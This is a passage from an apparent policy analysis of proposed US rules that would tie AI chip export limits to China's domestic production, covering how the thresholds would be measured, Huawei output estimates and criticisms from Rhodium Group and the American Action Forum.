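| None | – | No exports | – | – |

Suppose Chinese companies want about 2.8 million AI chips a year, which is Huawei's expected 2026 output plus an H20 order the size of 2025's. A chip would then need yearly production of about 700,000 to qualify. By Epoch AI's estimates, only the 950PR reaches that number, and it has the slowest memory of the three Huawei chips, so the H20 would have more than twice the permitted bandwidth. If demand were above 3 million chips, no Huawei chip would qualify, and BIS would have to refuse everything.

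The draft doesn't specify how to combine the measures. It requires BIS to use at least TPP, interconnect bandwidth and "memory capacity bandwidth", which could mean capacity, bandwidth or both. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei's chips have on average almost 60 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, while the H20 has 15 percent. The H20 would therefore pass easily on TPP but fail on memory if the 950PR set the limit. BIS would have to refuse it if a chip must stay under every limit, but might not if a chip only has to stay under a combined score. The same choice determined whether the H800 could be exported in 2022.

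The draft also does not let the limit fall from one year to the next, unless the commerce secretary tells Congress that a specific security threat requires it. This gives companies some certainty, but the limit could overstate what China can make. Huawei's 910C, for example, depends on a dwindling stockpile of foreign HBM. The draft counts a chip as Chinese if a Chinese company designed it and it was physically made in China, with no mention of where its memory came from. If the 910C had set the limit before the memory ran out, the limit would have stayed there, and Chinese companies could have imported chips they could no longer match.

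The 5 percent cap might make the limit on individual chips mostly irrelevant. The rented clusters in ChinaTalk's estimate would use up the whole allowance unless the United States had the equivalent of at least 24 million H100s, roughly Nvidia's entire output for 2026. Counting the chips inside China as well would probably put China over the cap already, and BIS would then have to presume denial even for a chip well under the 110 percent limit.

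Rhodium Group objects to a sliding scale mainly because of the incentive it gives Beijing. If Washington relaxes its limits whenever Chinese chips improve, supporting Huawei brings China better domestic chips and better American ones. Chinese companies would also keep buying some Huawei chips in case Washington tightens its limits again. SCALE's 25 percent test weakens the incentive, because a few prototypes would not raise the limit. The draft also says it does not require the government to relax controls or approve a licence. But a Chinese company that reached mass production would raise the limit for its American competitors.

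BIS needs a chip's data sheet to apply a fixed limit. To apply a rolling limit, it also needs to know how many chips China makes, and estimates differ widely. Rhodium Group reports that US government sources put Huawei's 2025 capacity at 200,000 Ascend chips, while others put it at 700,000 or more because Huawei had obtained processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through intermediaries. An error of that size could decide whether a chip meets the 25 percent test.

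### Chips just below the line

Critics of thresholds argue that any threshold gives designers a target. Nvidia's H20 and L2 support this argument, since both sit just under a limit from 2023. Adding an intermediate category, as BIS did that year, doesn't remove this incentive, because designers can aim just below that category instead.

Each of Nvidia's redesigns gave up something different: the H800 lost link speed, the H20 lost arithmetic speed, and the card planned after the April 2025 letter would have lost memory bandwidth. A chip just below a well-chosen limit is still much weaker than one that exceeds it, and simulations by Ning and Wentzlaff suggest that adding limits narrows the range of performance that compliant designs can reach. Redesigns undermine a limit most when it leaves out a specification that buyers value, as the 2023 rule did with memory.

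A limit on total TPP can also make a per-chip threshold matter less, because chips just under the threshold count for almost as much as chips just over it. BIS's November rule doesn't get the full benefit, since it adds up only chips that already exceed the limits in 3A090. Counting every data-centre accelerator would remove the advantage of designing chips just below the threshold, but data centres would have to track more chips.

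The other main criticism is that limits push Chinese buyers towards Chinese suppliers. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute that opposes broad chip restrictions, argues in *The GAIN AI Act in Context* for narrow controls based on evidence of clear security threats, along with faster growth of US production and infrastructure. Rhodium Group agrees that the 2022 controls greatly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. But it doubts that relaxing them would reverse this, because Chinese leaders no longer want to depend on the United States, wherever the threshold is set. In 2024 China's economic planning agency adopted energy-efficiency rules that technically bar companies from installing the H20, although the government may not have enforced them.

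This criticism applies to export controls in general more than to any particular specification. How much it matters for the choice of threshold depends on what Chinese factories can supply. While Huawei is short of HBM, a limit on memory bandwidth costs American companies sales without immediately leading to many more Chinese chips. BIS would have to revise the limit as Chinese memory production grows.

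How quickly BIS can revise its limits depends heavily on the method it uses. It restricted the H20 immediately with a private letter, but took a year to publish the rule that closed the gap that had allowed the H800. The bills in Congress would delay new measures by at least 18 months. When designers will try to get around a limit, a published number that the agency can change quickly is more workable than one fixed by Congress, even if the agency's first number is wrong.
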